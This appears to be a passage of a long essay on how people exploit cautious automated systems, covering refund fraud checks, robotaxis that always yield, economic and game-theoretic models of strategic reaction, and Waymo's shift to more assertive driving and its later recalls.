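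Checking photographs can also lead a company to refuse honest customers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a reviewer is right 61% of the time about both real and fake pictures. The reviewer will reject 61 false claims and 351 honest ones, so 85% of the people refused will be honest. Even a reviewer who is right 94% of the time will reject 54 honest claims along with 94 false ones. Real reviewers usually have other evidence besides a picture, so they should do better than 61%.

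Raising the penalty for false claims doesn't reduce the average harm to honest customers. Suppose each claim is for a $20 refund and checks wrongly reject 5% of honest claims. If the only penalty is refusal, the shop has to check every claim, and 5% of honest customers lose $20. If the shop also charges a $180 penalty, it can check a tenth of the claims, and 0.5% of honest customers lose $200. The average loss is $1 per honest claim either way, and this is true of any penalty as long as the shop checks just enough claims to deter lying. A higher penalty saves the shop money on checks, but only more accurate checks reduce the average loss.

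Retailers are most likely to question claims for expensive goods, because each false claim costs so much. If a check costs £6 and a phone costs £750, checking saves money once more than 0.8% of claims are false. In November 2026, a BBC *Watchdog* investigation found that customers of the British electronics chain Currys had opened their parcels to find dummy phones, bags of rice or a used laptop, and disputes over refunds followed. Tech Times UK's *Woman Pays £750 for iPhone From Currys* (2026) describes one customer who received the same fake phone three times.

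The investigation raised questions about how Currys checks returned electronics. One possible explanation is that someone bought a phone, returned a dummy in its box for a refund, and the shop then resold the box. The next buyer can only report finding a dummy, and a thief would make the same claim. If the shop were strict with that buyer, it would be punishing the victim of an earlier fraud that it had failed to catch.

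A customer in this position needs someone who can look beyond the claim itself, for example at the history of that particular box. Software that follows a fixed list of reasons for refusal can't do this unless it is connected to those records. Merchants complained to Zhang and colleagues that the platforms' chatbots couldn't analyse pictures and often misread cases. These merchants were mostly losing money to wrongful approvals, but a bot that can't tell a real defect from a fake one will also refuse honest customers once a company tells it to be strict.

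Order 116 gives merchants and consumers a partial remedy. Article 19 requires a platform that takes a measure against either under its rules to explain why and provide a convenient way to appeal. If only AI or similar technology handled the appeal, the merchant or consumer can demand that a human decide. Each human review costs the platform *c*, the expense it avoided by automating. But only people who think the decision was wrong will ask for one, and a liar who expects a careful review has less reason to appeal than an honest customer does.

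## Why designers did not plan for people's reactions

If the designers of a driverless car estimate how often people will step in front of it by watching how people behave around human drivers, they rely on the *fixed-response assumption*, which is that people will behave after a system's launch as they did before it. A shop makes the same assumption if it stops checking refund claims because few were false while it was checking. Designers rarely state this assumption, which is built into the data, simulators and safety measures they use.

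### Where the assumption enters

Developers train and test driving software in simulators, where mistakes hurt nobody. The simplest simulators replay a log, a recording of real traffic. The software controls the car that made the recording, and everyone else repeats their recorded movements no matter what the software does.

Log replay understates the downsides of caution because the recorded pedestrians don't react to the new car. Suppose a pedestrian in the log waited at the kerb while a human driver went past. In the replay she waits no matter how slowly the new car drives. If the car stops for her, the simulator adds a few seconds to the trip, but it can't show that she would have crossed, or that a month later she would no longer wait for such cars at all.

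Replay also fails more obviously when a car departs from the recording, because the other road users don't get out of its way. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replayed logs around a car that drove differently from the recorded one, for example by slowing down or turning another way. The car collided with at least one other road user in 83% of 2,636 scenes. The researchers had picked scenes where a collision was likely, so this is not a failure rate for log replay in general.

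Some developers still choose to replay recorded traffic, for good reason. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a training method that rewards software for driving like the human expert in the recording. If the other traffic reacted to the software, the expert's path would no longer be the right comparison. This may be a good way to teach a car to drive, but during training the car never encounters anyone who reacts to it.

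Even tests with reactive traffic usually simulate each encounter as if it were the first. A scene in *ReactSim-Bench* lasts nine seconds, including one second of history, which is too short for a pedestrian to learn that a car always stops, whether from meeting several such cars or from watching a video.

The way safety is measured is a third reason designers overlooked people's reactions. The best-known comparison between Waymo and human drivers counts injury crashes per mile, so a car would score very well even if other road users took its turn at every crossing. Koopman and Widen (2024) give a more serious example from San Francisco, where robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Often the car had stopped to avoid a crash in a situation it couldn't handle, which didn't look dangerous, but the stop itself put other people at risk. A count of crashes leaves out both this risk and any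 increase in the number of people who make the car stop on purpose.

### Three theories of how people adapt

Economists encountered this problem with inflation. By the 1970s, governments used large statistical models to predict what a change in policy would do. Economists had used past data to estimate the models' equations for how households and firms behave. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected that people's behaviour in those data was their best response to the policies of the time, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". This argument is now called the Lucas critique.

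In one of his examples, a supplier who sees the price of its product rise can't tell at first whether customers want more of it or whether all prices are rising, so it produces a little more. Data from years of steady inflation will therefore show that output rises when prices rise faster than usual. But if a government relied on this pattern and permanently raised inflation to increase output, suppliers would come to expect the higher inflation, and the extra output would disappear.

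Years of recordings show pedestrians waiting at the kerb for cars, but those pedestrians were facing drivers who might not stop. A designer may overlook this and assume that pedestrians will wait for any car.

Lucas also explained that a model can predict the next few months very well and still be useless for comparing policies, because the policy hardly changes during those months. In the same way, software can predict very accurately where a pedestrian will be in five seconds even if it cannot predict how pedestrians will behave after two years of cars that always yield. Lucas said that earlier economists such as Friedman, Muth and Knight had at least implied most of what was in his essay, so the idea long predates robotaxis.

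His argument shows that behaviour will change but gives little indication of how much. He thought outsiders could forecast people's reactions to a rule only if people understood it. If a government changes its policy without announcing a pattern, people work out the pattern gradually and the effects are unpredictable. Robotaxi companies are in this position when they use unannounced software updates to change how their cars drive.

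Computer scientists later studied the same problem in systems that sort people. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players:

1. The "Jury" publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features.
2. The "Contestant" sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost.
3. The Jury scores well if the rule still sorts people by what they were like before they changed anything.

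The Contestant does best by changing whenever acceptance is worth more than the money or effort needed to change. In the paper's example, a school admits children from homes with many books because such children do well. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

A Jury that expects this can set a higher threshold. Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 60 books to any family. If the school asks for 159, a family with 100 will buy 59 more, but a family with 99 would have to buy 60 and would gain nothing. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, although some had to buy books they didn't need.

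Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can find a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books. For costs in general, no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The researchers also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimate of their costs was wrong.

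Requiring more evidence works only if faking it is difficult or risky. Now that customers can generate fake photographs of broken items, a shop gains little by asking for three instead of one. Driving software has a similar problem when it judges whether someone is about to step off the kerb, because a pedestrian can lean forward without effort or risk while the car is still far away.

The third theory covers systems that learn from the behaviour they cause. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies usually deal with such changes by retraining the system on new data, and the researchers asked where repeated retraining leads.

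Let θ stand for the system's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce when the system uses those settings. A setting θ* is a *stable point* if it is the best setting for the data it produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ*)

Retraining at a stable point leaves the setting unchanged. An *optimal* setting has the lowest average loss when each setting θ is evaluated on the data it produces, D(θ). The designer may be able to reach a stable point just by retraining repeatedly, but has to know how people will react to find the optimal setting.

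Retraining settles down if people don't react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues express the strength of the reaction as εβ/γ, where ε measures how far the data can move when the setting moves by one unit, β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the setting changes, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to a single stable point by at most that number. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, repeats the condition and notes that convergence isn't guaranteed without it.

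### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Let θ be a car's caution, where 0 means it drives like an ordinary person and 1 means it stops whenever anyone is near the road. Let *r* be the share of encounters in which a pedestrian steps out in front of the car.

- People react to caution: *r* = 0.02 + 0.8θ
- Designers react to people: θ = 0.1 + 0.5*r*

The second rule is plausible because software that learns from its own fleet's records will slow down for more people if more people step out.

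Before the launch, the designers see people step out in front of ordinary drivers 2% of the time. They assume this won't change and set θ to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. The car's caution then leads more people to step out, and the designers adjust.

| | Rate the designers expect | Caution they choose (θ) | Rate after people react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2.0% | 0.110 | 10.8% |
| First adjustment | 10.8% | 0.154 | 14.3% |
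| Second adjustment | 14.3% | 0.172 | 15.7% |
| Third adjustment | 15.7% | 0.179 | 16.3% |
| Stable point | 16.7% | 0.183 | 16.7% |

The first forecast of *r* is off by a factor of more than five, and the final rate is more than eight times the original. Caution rises by only about two thirds, from 0.11 to 0.18, so someone who looked only at the car's settings would miss most of the change.

The loop settles because one extra unit of caution brings 0.8 more people into the road, and designers respond to those people with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 more units of caution. Each adjustment is therefore 40% as large as the one before. If this product were 1 or more, the adjustments would never shrink. For example, if people reacted with a strength of 2.5 instead of 0.8, the product would be 1.25. The rate would be about 30% after launch and 64% after the first adjustment. After the second, someone would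 step out in every encounter, and the car's caution would stop rising at 0.6 only because *r* can't go above 100%.

A retraining loop can also swing back and forth if people react in the opposite direction to the designers. In a small example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the setting is a half or more and 1 when it is less. Retraining then produces the settings 1, 0, 1, 0 forever and never reaches the best setting, a half. A shop could get stuck in the same cycle if it checked every refund claim when false claims were common and none when they were rare. Always checking a random share of claims would avoid the swings.

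A stable point can still be a bad outcome. In the invented example, the designers end up expecting 16.7% and seeing 16.7%, so they have no forecasting error from which to learn that their own policy caused the rate. Suppose each person who steps out also delays a passenger. The designers treat *r* as given in every round, so they never consider this delay when choosing θ. Designers who knew about the 0.8 might choose slightly less caution, if they could do so without hitting more people. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable point does not depend on how strongly people react and can be worse than the best setting by any amount.

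The model is too simple because it assumes that people react fully before the designers measure them. Perdomo and colleagues similarly assume that the same system always produces the same behaviour. In practice, people take months or years to learn how a car behaves. Slow learning leads to the same stable point, but early measurements underestimate how strongly people will eventually react.

No study described so far measures anything like the 0.8. Drivers cut in about two metres closer to Waymos than to other cars, but that figure comes from one period, so it doesn't show how the gap changes when Waymos become more cautious.

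### Who saw it coming

People inside and outside the car industry predicted the problem years before robotaxis were common. Stern mentions a 2013 article in which Jason Torchinsky of the car site Jalopnik suggested, ten years before the cone campaign in San Francisco, that people would trap driverless cars by standing in their way or putting cones around them. *Autonomous Vehicles, Malicious Drivers*, a March 2016 column in The Truth About Cars, said that drivers would use an empty lane to pass a queue and then push in ahead of a Google car. "The Google car has to let you in," the columnist wrote, because of the liability.

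Three more warnings came that autumn. Millard-Ball published his model of pedestrians and cars that always yield. The London School of Economics released its survey on combative drivers, which covered nearly 12,000 people across Europe, according to Marketplace's *Volvo is leaving its driverless cars unmarked to avoid bullying* (2016). Stern quotes one British driver as saying, "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round." Dietmar Exler, then head of Mercedes-Benz in the United States, expected drivers at a merge to look for the driverless car and cut in there, according to The Truth About Cars' *Aggressive Human Drivers Will Be Able to Bully Autonomous Cars* (2016).

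Volvo acted on the warnings by leaving its test cars unmarked. Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer there, said it would be scientifically interesting to mark some cars and compare how people treated them. He expected a difference, "but I don't know how and to what extent" (Neowin, *Volvo's self-driving cars will be unmarked*). Leaving all the cars unmarked protected them but meant Volvo could not make that comparison. Soni and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2022, with 18 men and one disguised Prius.

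In June 2019 Eric Meyhofer, then head of Uber's self-driving unit, told a conference in Washington that people bullied its test cars. He said they felt they could be more aggressive "because we won't take a position on it, or we'll allow it". Gizmodo, which took his remarks from the Telegraph, adds that drivers followed the cars closely and sometimes ignored the cars' right of way at four-way stops. Uber's cars still had people on board to take over.

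Some people in the industry had thought about how the public would react, but individual warnings don't always change how a company works. In a 2021 editorial, Paul Hansen wrote that the public and city planners had begun to notice Millard-Ball's paper, but that the car industry perhaps had not.

### Not knowing, accepting, or finding out late

Designers may have failed to plan for three different reasons, and companies would have needed different remedies for each.

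Designers may not have known how people would react. This is hard to believe of the large car companies after 2016, but it may be true of the engineers who built particular tools. An engineer testing whether a car stops in time has no reason to ask whether people will step out in front of it more often next year. Small firms that buy a chatbot may well not have known either. The British shop owner whose bot offered 80% off seems never to have considered that a customer might spend an hour arguing with it.

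Designers may have known about the problem and accepted it in exchange for safety and permission to operate. The best evidence is Meyhofer's "we'll allow it," though one remark at a conference doesn't show that Uber had weighed the delays against the injuries. Doing so would still have favored accepting the delays. In the invented example, pedestrians step out 167 times in 1,000 encounters instead of 20. If a delay costs $1 and an injury costs $1 million, the extra delays cost $147 per 1,000 encounters, which could never justify hitting someone. Regulators also gave companies a strong reason to accept delays, since Cruise lost its California permits because of collisions.

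A correct forecast of people's reactions would therefore have changed very little about when the cars brake, but it could have changed how many remote staff a company hires, which streets it starts with, and what a passenger can do when someone blocks the car. These preparations are a better test of whether a company had thought the problem through. Waymo had few remote assistants on duty, and a passenger under attack couldn't sound the horn. If Waymo had planned for people who block cars on purpose, it had planned only for short and harmless cases.

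Alternatively, designers may have expected the behaviour but been unable to tell how common it would be until they had many cars on the road. Coelingh said as much in 2016. A pilot is a poor way to find out, because most passers-by have not yet learned how the cars behave. In the invented example, if only one in 20 people knows, people would step out in 2.4% of encounters during the pilot, compared with 2% in front of ordinary drivers. Researchers would need about 17,600 encounters with each kind of car to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Once everyone knows, people would step out in front of the same car in 10.8% of encounters.

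Early tests were also misleading because the cars had backup drivers. Stern points out that every Waymo people attacked in Chandler, Arizona, had one, and expected more trouble once the cars were empty. A backup driver can shout, call the police or take the wheel, so the test cars still posed most of the credible threat that the finished product would lack.

For the car companies, the most likely explanation is a mixture of the last two reasons. Their executives expected some bullying and thought it was worth tolerating, but had no good way to estimate how much there would be. The difficulty of estimating it becomes a weaker excuse with each year of service, because a company with thousands of cars now has the records to do so.

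### What safety standards ask for

Safety standards already require car makers to consider misuse, so a company can't ignore other people's behaviour. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by the car's user or other road participants. The 2022 edition also added a chapter on what companies should watch for after launch.

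The standard covers less of the problem than it seems to. It excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Putting a cone on a bonnet might well count as feature abuse, but walking out in front of a car probably doesn't, since pedestrians cross roads all the time. The larger gap is that the standard deals only with unreasonable risk of harm. One of its examples of an acceptable risk level is a certain number of kilometres per accident. Someone who makes a car wait for ten seconds has harmed nobody, so a company can follow the standard in full without asking how often that happens.

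The American standard UL 4600 goes further, covering foreseeable abuse, malicious physical acts by pedestrians and other road users, and changes in behaviour over the vehicle's lifetime (UL, 2023). A company has to argue that the risk is acceptable despite these. It doesn't have to show that the car can provide full service, and the standard excludes aspects of quality unrelated to safety.

In UL's example, a company decides that its cars won't operate in snow, but it still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast. It can argue, with evidence, that such snow is rare enough for an occasional stop in the lane to be an acceptable risk. This argument works because the car's behaviour doesn't affect the weather. If a company argues that people rarely force its cars to stop, using records from before people learned that they could, it is again assuming that people's responses are fixed. The requirement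 to consider changes in behaviour should catch this mistake if reviewers know to look for it.

Koopman and Widen want to change these standards' basic definitions, partly because of the robotaxis that blocked emergency crews. If the definition of safety included the risk a stopped car creates for people elsewhere, companies would have to count at least the most harmful forced stops.

### Simulated people who react

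Simulators have improved since the first robotaxis. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists three ways that common simulators move the surrounding traffic. Some replay recorded traffic, some use simple rules for following the car ahead, and some use models trained on recorded traffic. Waymax, a simulator for driving research, offers all three.

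Traffic simulated with learned models does react to the test car. In *ReactSim-Bench*, other road users caused an average of 0.98 collisions per scene when they replayed recorded logs, and 0.14 when the best learned models controlled them. When those models also controlled the test car, there were about 0.01 collisions per scene. They are much better at continuing a recording than at dealing with a car that does something they didn't predict. The models that matched real traffic most closely did not always react best.

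So far, training with simulated traffic that reacts to the car seems to improve driving software slightly. In *SimScale* (2025), one version scored 44.4 on a set of difficult scenes when trained with reactive traffic and 43.7 without it. Another scored 46.7 instead of 45.6. Both improved even though the reactive training used fewer simulated scenes. These scores measure how well the car drives, so they don't show whether people who know its policy could exploit it.

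Simulated drivers in these models no longer follow fixed movements, but their habits are still fixed. A simulated driver who brakes when the car cuts in learned to do so from recorded drivers, most of whom were dealing with other people. If designers make the car more cautious, the simulated driver keeps reacting as before. This is the mistake Lucas described, because a new policy changes people's habits.

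The way researchers grade simulated traffic adds to the problem. *ReactSim-Bench* counts collisions, near misses, driving off the road and similar faults. A simulated driver who had learned to push in front of cautious cars would gain nothing on these measures and could lose points for near misses. To simulate exploitation realistically, a developer would have to reward the simulated people for getting through first and let them keep what they learned from one encounter to the next. The time the car lost would then be a direct estimate of its exploitability.

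Such a simulation would show the worst case, in which everyone knows the car's policy and feels no guilt about exploiting it. To forecast behavior on a real street, the developer would also need to know how fast people learn the policy and how many of them would exploit it to save ten seconds. Those numbers can come only from records of the same streets over several years.

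## Cars that assert themselves and penalise bullying

People step out in front of a car that always yields because they lose nothing by it, so a company that wants to discourage them has to restore some risk or penalty. Researchers have tested a real car that keeps a small chance of not yielding, and a simulated one that yields but makes the next encounter slower. Waymo has also made its robotaxis more assertive, but mainly to keep traffic moving.

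### How Sequential Chicken works

In the one-shot game of chicken, each side decides once. Real pedestrians and drivers keep adjusting as they approach each other, and Sequential Chicken copies this by splitting the approach into turns. Soni and Fox set out the rules:

1. The car and the pedestrian each move along a line of squares towards the point where their paths cross. The car has *y* squares left and the pedestrian has *x*.
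2. On each turn, both choose at the same moment to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares).
3. They crash if both are in the last two squares, numbered 0 and 1, at the same time.
4. Both want to arrive quickly, and a crash is as bad for each of them as losing a fixed number of seconds.

Nobody can stop completely, swerve or signal. Let V(*y*, *x*) be the pair of results, one for each side, that the two can expect from a given position if both play as well as possible. It depends on where they could be one turn later:

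| | Pedestrian goes slow | Pedestrian goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes slow** | V(*y*−1, *x*−1) | V(*y*−1, *x*−2) |
| **Car goes fast** | V(*y*−2, *x*−1) | V(*y*−2, *x*−2) |

V(*y*, *x*) is each side's payoff in the Nash equilibrium of this table. Every move brings both sides closer to the crossing point, so a computer can calculate V for every position by working backwards from those where the game ends.

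When the two sides are equally far away, the equilibrium is for each to choose at random whether to go slow. Suppose a turn lasts one second and a crash is as bad as losing 100 seconds. If both sides are 19 squares away, each goes slow on that turn about 10% of the time. This rises to about 27% at 15 squares and about half at 11 squares. As soon as only one side goes slow, the tie breaks and the other goes first.

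At three squares, the players should in effect toss a coin. If both go slow, they are still level at two squares, and a crash is then unavoidable.

The chance that neither side has yielded shrinks on every turn but never reaches zero, which makes the threat of a crash credible. How often the players crash depends on how bad a crash is. If a crash counts as losing 100 seconds, two evenly matched players crash a few times in every thousand meetings. If it counts as losing 1,000,000 seconds, the figure used earlier for a real collision, they start yielding much further away. With enough room, each then loses at most about a second on average, including the expected loss from crashes, so the chance of a crash can't be more than about one in a million.

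### A trial with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox ran the first test of the model with people and a real driverless vehicle. They used OpenPodcar2, a small open-source vehicle that carries one passenger. Its camera tracked the pedestrian, and every half second its software estimated when the vehicle and the pedestrian would each reach the point where their paths crossed. If one would be clear before the other arrived, the vehicle carried on. Otherwise it played a turn of Sequential Chicken and either kept its speed or halved it. The researchers set the crash cost in its software to 100 seconds.

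Twenty-seven volunteers made 20 crossings each. For safety, the researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. They slowed the pedestrians to match by telling them to put one foot in each floor tile. They also removed pedestrians from the images that the vehicle's standard safety software used to detect obstacles, so the software could not stop for them. Instead, a researcher in the passenger seat held down a switch that cut the motors when released.

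The recordings contained 5,773 data points, and in 572 of them the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian eventually won 57% of these contests. That figure doesn't show who would win on a street, because the experimenter deliberately kept the contests close by starting the vehicle nearer after the pedestrian won and further back after the pedestrian lost.

Hardly anyone had yielded four metres from the crossing point, but nearly everyone had by the end. The model matched this pattern closely except in the last metre, where people yielded almost every time and the model predicted they would yield about half the time. This may be partly because the model has no action for standing still.

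The model fitted best with a crash cost of only 3 seconds. People would give up far more time than that to avoid a real collision, but a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second was very unlikely to hurt them, and they knew that someone could stop it. Soni and Fox also suggest that people were partly avoiding the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close, since the model treats a near miss within the same square as a crash. Earlier experiments with board games and virtual reality had also produced surprisingly low crash costs.

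The researcher in the vehicle had to make three emergency stops. All three pedestrians said they had been testing the researcher on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the emergency switch. Although the vehicle's software no longer always gave way, the researcher did, and these volunteers exploited that.

A commercial car would have the same problem. If its emergency braking always works, a pedestrian who knows this can ignore any threat from the rest of the software. If the car sometimes withholds braking to keep the threat credible, it is more dangerous to everyone.

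The trial also had no comparison group facing a vehicle that always yielded. It shows that people's behaviour in this setting fits the model, but it can't show that a vehicle using the model is bullied less.

### Making the next encounter slower

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for a deterrent that never involves a crash. They used the folk theorem from game theory, under which players who meet repeatedly can keep each other cooperating by threatening punishment in later rounds. Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off, so they looked for the punishment with the smallest loss to the car.

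In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then makes a best response to it. Here the car leads and the human driver follows. Let π be the car's policy and M(π) the human's best response to it, and let V_car and V_human be what each of them earns. The car's best policy overall, called the Stackelberg equilibrium, is:

π that maximises V_car(π, M(π))

A *Stackelberg punishment* adds a cap, θ, on what the human can earn:

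π that maximises V_car(π, M(π)), provided that V_human(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

The car does as well as it can for itself while making sure that the other driver gets no more than θ.

The researchers tried this in an online game where a human-controlled car and a simulated self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite sides. Whichever car started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. Each player's car started closer in half of the 20 rounds.

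The 18 people in the control group faced a car that always backed off the bridge if they drove onto it. The other 37 faced a car that behaved the same way until the player bullied it by forcing it to give up its right of way or blocking it until time ran out. In the next round, the car drove onto the bridge and blocked the player for 18 seconds, long enough to limit their earnings to 2 cents. If the player then behaved, the car went back to cooperating. This is tit-for-tat, the strategy that GPT-5.2 mostly used in the British experiment.

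About 15% of players never bullied the car. Of those who did, 16 were in the control group and 31 were in the group that faced punishment. All 16 in the control group bullied the car more than once. In the punishment group, 14 stopped after their first attempt and 17 did it again, though most of these stopped after a few rounds. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Players in the control group knew they were taking advantage of the car. Of these players, 91% called the car's driving fair but only 32% called their own fair, compared with 73% in the other group. One player in the control group wrote of the "completely submissive" car, "I just did whatever was in my own best interests".

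The horn makes these results harder to interpret. The punishing car honked while players were bullying it and throughout the next round, while the control car never honked. Some players may have stopped bullying it because the noise annoyed or embarrassed them. Cooper and colleagues think the slow rounds mattered more, because players mentioned them in the survey afterwards. One complained that the car "went agonizingly slow". But the researchers noticed that players who heard no horn didn't understand why the car was blocking them. On a real bridge, a driver who didn't understand might think the car was faulty.

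### Why the bridge is easier than a street

The punishment works because it costs the bully much more than bullying gains. In the researchers' simplified version of the game, a player who crosses first can earn about 12 cents, and one who waits for the other car earns about 10. A bully therefore gains about 2 cents but loses 8 to 10 cents to the punishment in the next round. If only one bully in five met a car that remembered the bullying, though, bullying would at least break even.

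Every player on the bridge met the same car 20 times. A driver in San Francisco who cuts in front of a Waymo will probably meet a different Waymo next time, and none of the cars will have a record of what happened. A fleet could share records of number plates, but the company would be tracking the behaviour of people who never agreed to deal with it. Pedestrians would be even harder to identify, unless the company used facial recognition.

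The punishing car also had no passengers and no traffic behind it. On a real street, a car that blocked a bridge for 18 seconds to punish one driver would delay everybody else trying to cross.

Computing a punishment for real traffic would be hard too. Even simplified to four positions for each car, the bridge game had about 2.6 million possible states. The method is efficient only when the players take turns and each action has one possible result. If chance plays a part or the players move at the same time, no efficient method exists unless P = NP, and traffic involves both.

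Without a cap, the formula also makes the car's best policy on the bridge always to cross first, even when the human has the right of way. Cooper and colleagues avoided this by programming the car to follow the right-of-way rules unless someone had bullied it. A company that trained its cars only to save their passengers time could end up with cars that bully people.

A machine can also avoid abuse without penalising anyone. In 2015, Brščić and colleagues described a robot that predicted when children were likely to abuse it and moved towards adults, so that the children would risk being told off. A delivery robot on a pavement might be able to do the same, but a car in a traffic lane can't.

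### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to be extremely polite. Bindley says in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that the cars would always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop at the same time.

By June 2025, Waymos had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, as many human drivers do, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report summarised by SFist (2025). David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that engineers were testing more humanlike driving. He argued that an assertive driver is more predictable, and said the company's data showed the changes had made the cars safer.

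In December, Bindley reported that Waymo was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line to get around it, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. Waymos now go around the truck, as a person would.

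Neither of them mentioned people taking advantage of the cars, but the new style could still reduce exploitation. If a Waymo takes its turn when it reaches a junction first, other drivers can no longer count on going ahead of it. If it is already moving through the junction when another driver decides whether to go, it has settled who goes first without threatening a collision.

Nobody seems to have published figures on whether drivers or pedestrians push in less than before the change. Repeating the study of cut-ins with newer recordings would be a good test.

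Some people around the cars preferred the older, more cautious style. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crosswalk. He wasn't exploiting the car's caution, but it was assertive towards him anyway. But a passenger who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck now happily rides them there.

### Did assertiveness cause the later problems?

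Since autumn 2025, Waymo has had serious trouble with school buses, freeway construction zones and police directing traffic. The company and investigators have mostly attributed these problems to causes other than Waymo's new driving style.

| Problem | Cause given | Evidence of a link to assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling forward at crosswalks, 2025 | Waymo was testing more human driving | Direct, as Waymo confirmed the change |
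| Passing stopped school buses, September to November 2025 | Software judged that the car was in the bus's way | Indirect |
| Passing a school bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | None |
| Entering freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | Software missed the closure or gave other hazards priority | None |
| Entering closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Software failed to recognise and avoid them | None |
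| Moving off against police hand signals, 2026 | Software handled manually controlled junctions badly | None |

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and stay stopped until it turns off its flashing lights and pulls in its stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the American road safety regulator, describes Waymos that stopped correctly but drove on too early. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what others would do, and some then moved because the software classified them as blocking the school bus.

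Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It corrected the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

The feature served Ludwick's stated aim of keeping cars from disrupting traffic, and the faulty release reached most of the fleet the same month that police stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. But the filing attributes the problem to a prediction error and doesn't mention a more assertive style. The cars were also trying to get out of the bus's way, which is closer to misplaced politeness than to pushing in.

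An incident in Austin, Texas, two months after the correction had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

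According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymos drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. In May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone, and others had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Too much caution about one danger may have sent a car into another.

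Waymo updated the software in June and told the regulator that the new version recognised construction zones better. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported at the end of July that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days. But Rivers counts eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November, and that three more cars entered lanes closed with cones a few days later. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo's remedy for now is to keep them off freeways everywhere.

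The Waymo that tried to pass a police traffic break in November looked the most like an aggressive driver. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the cars behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, blames the software's difficulty with unfamiliar situations, and points out that even human drivers can find a traffic break confusing at first. But a confused human driver would probably slow down rather than try to pass. Nobody has published why the car tried to, so assertiveness can't be ruled out.

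Hogan also asks what happens if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer. If Waymo teaches its cars to obey anyone who waves them to a stop, pranksters will have another way to stop them.

A less direct link is still possible. Software that gives more weight to keeping traffic moving must give less to doubtful reasons for stopping, and in all of these failures the car should have stopped or stayed stopped. Testing this would require the rate of such failures per mile before and after each software release. Counting failures alone doesn't help much, because the fleet grew from 3,067 cars in the December 2025 recall to 4,488 a year later.

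Public records are a poor substitute for Waymo's own data. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of alleged incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Arizona legislators proposed requiring companies to report near misses, which would have helped settle the matter, but their bill failed.

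Waymo's overall safety figures don't show any harm from the change. In December 2025 the company reported 91% fewer of the most serious crashes than human drivers, and in September 2026 it reported 95% fewer. But these figures may cover all its miles so far, in which case older, more cautious driving could hide a recent decline in safety. Serious crashes are also too rare to show how often a car frightens someone on a crosswalk.

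### Should a machine threaten people?

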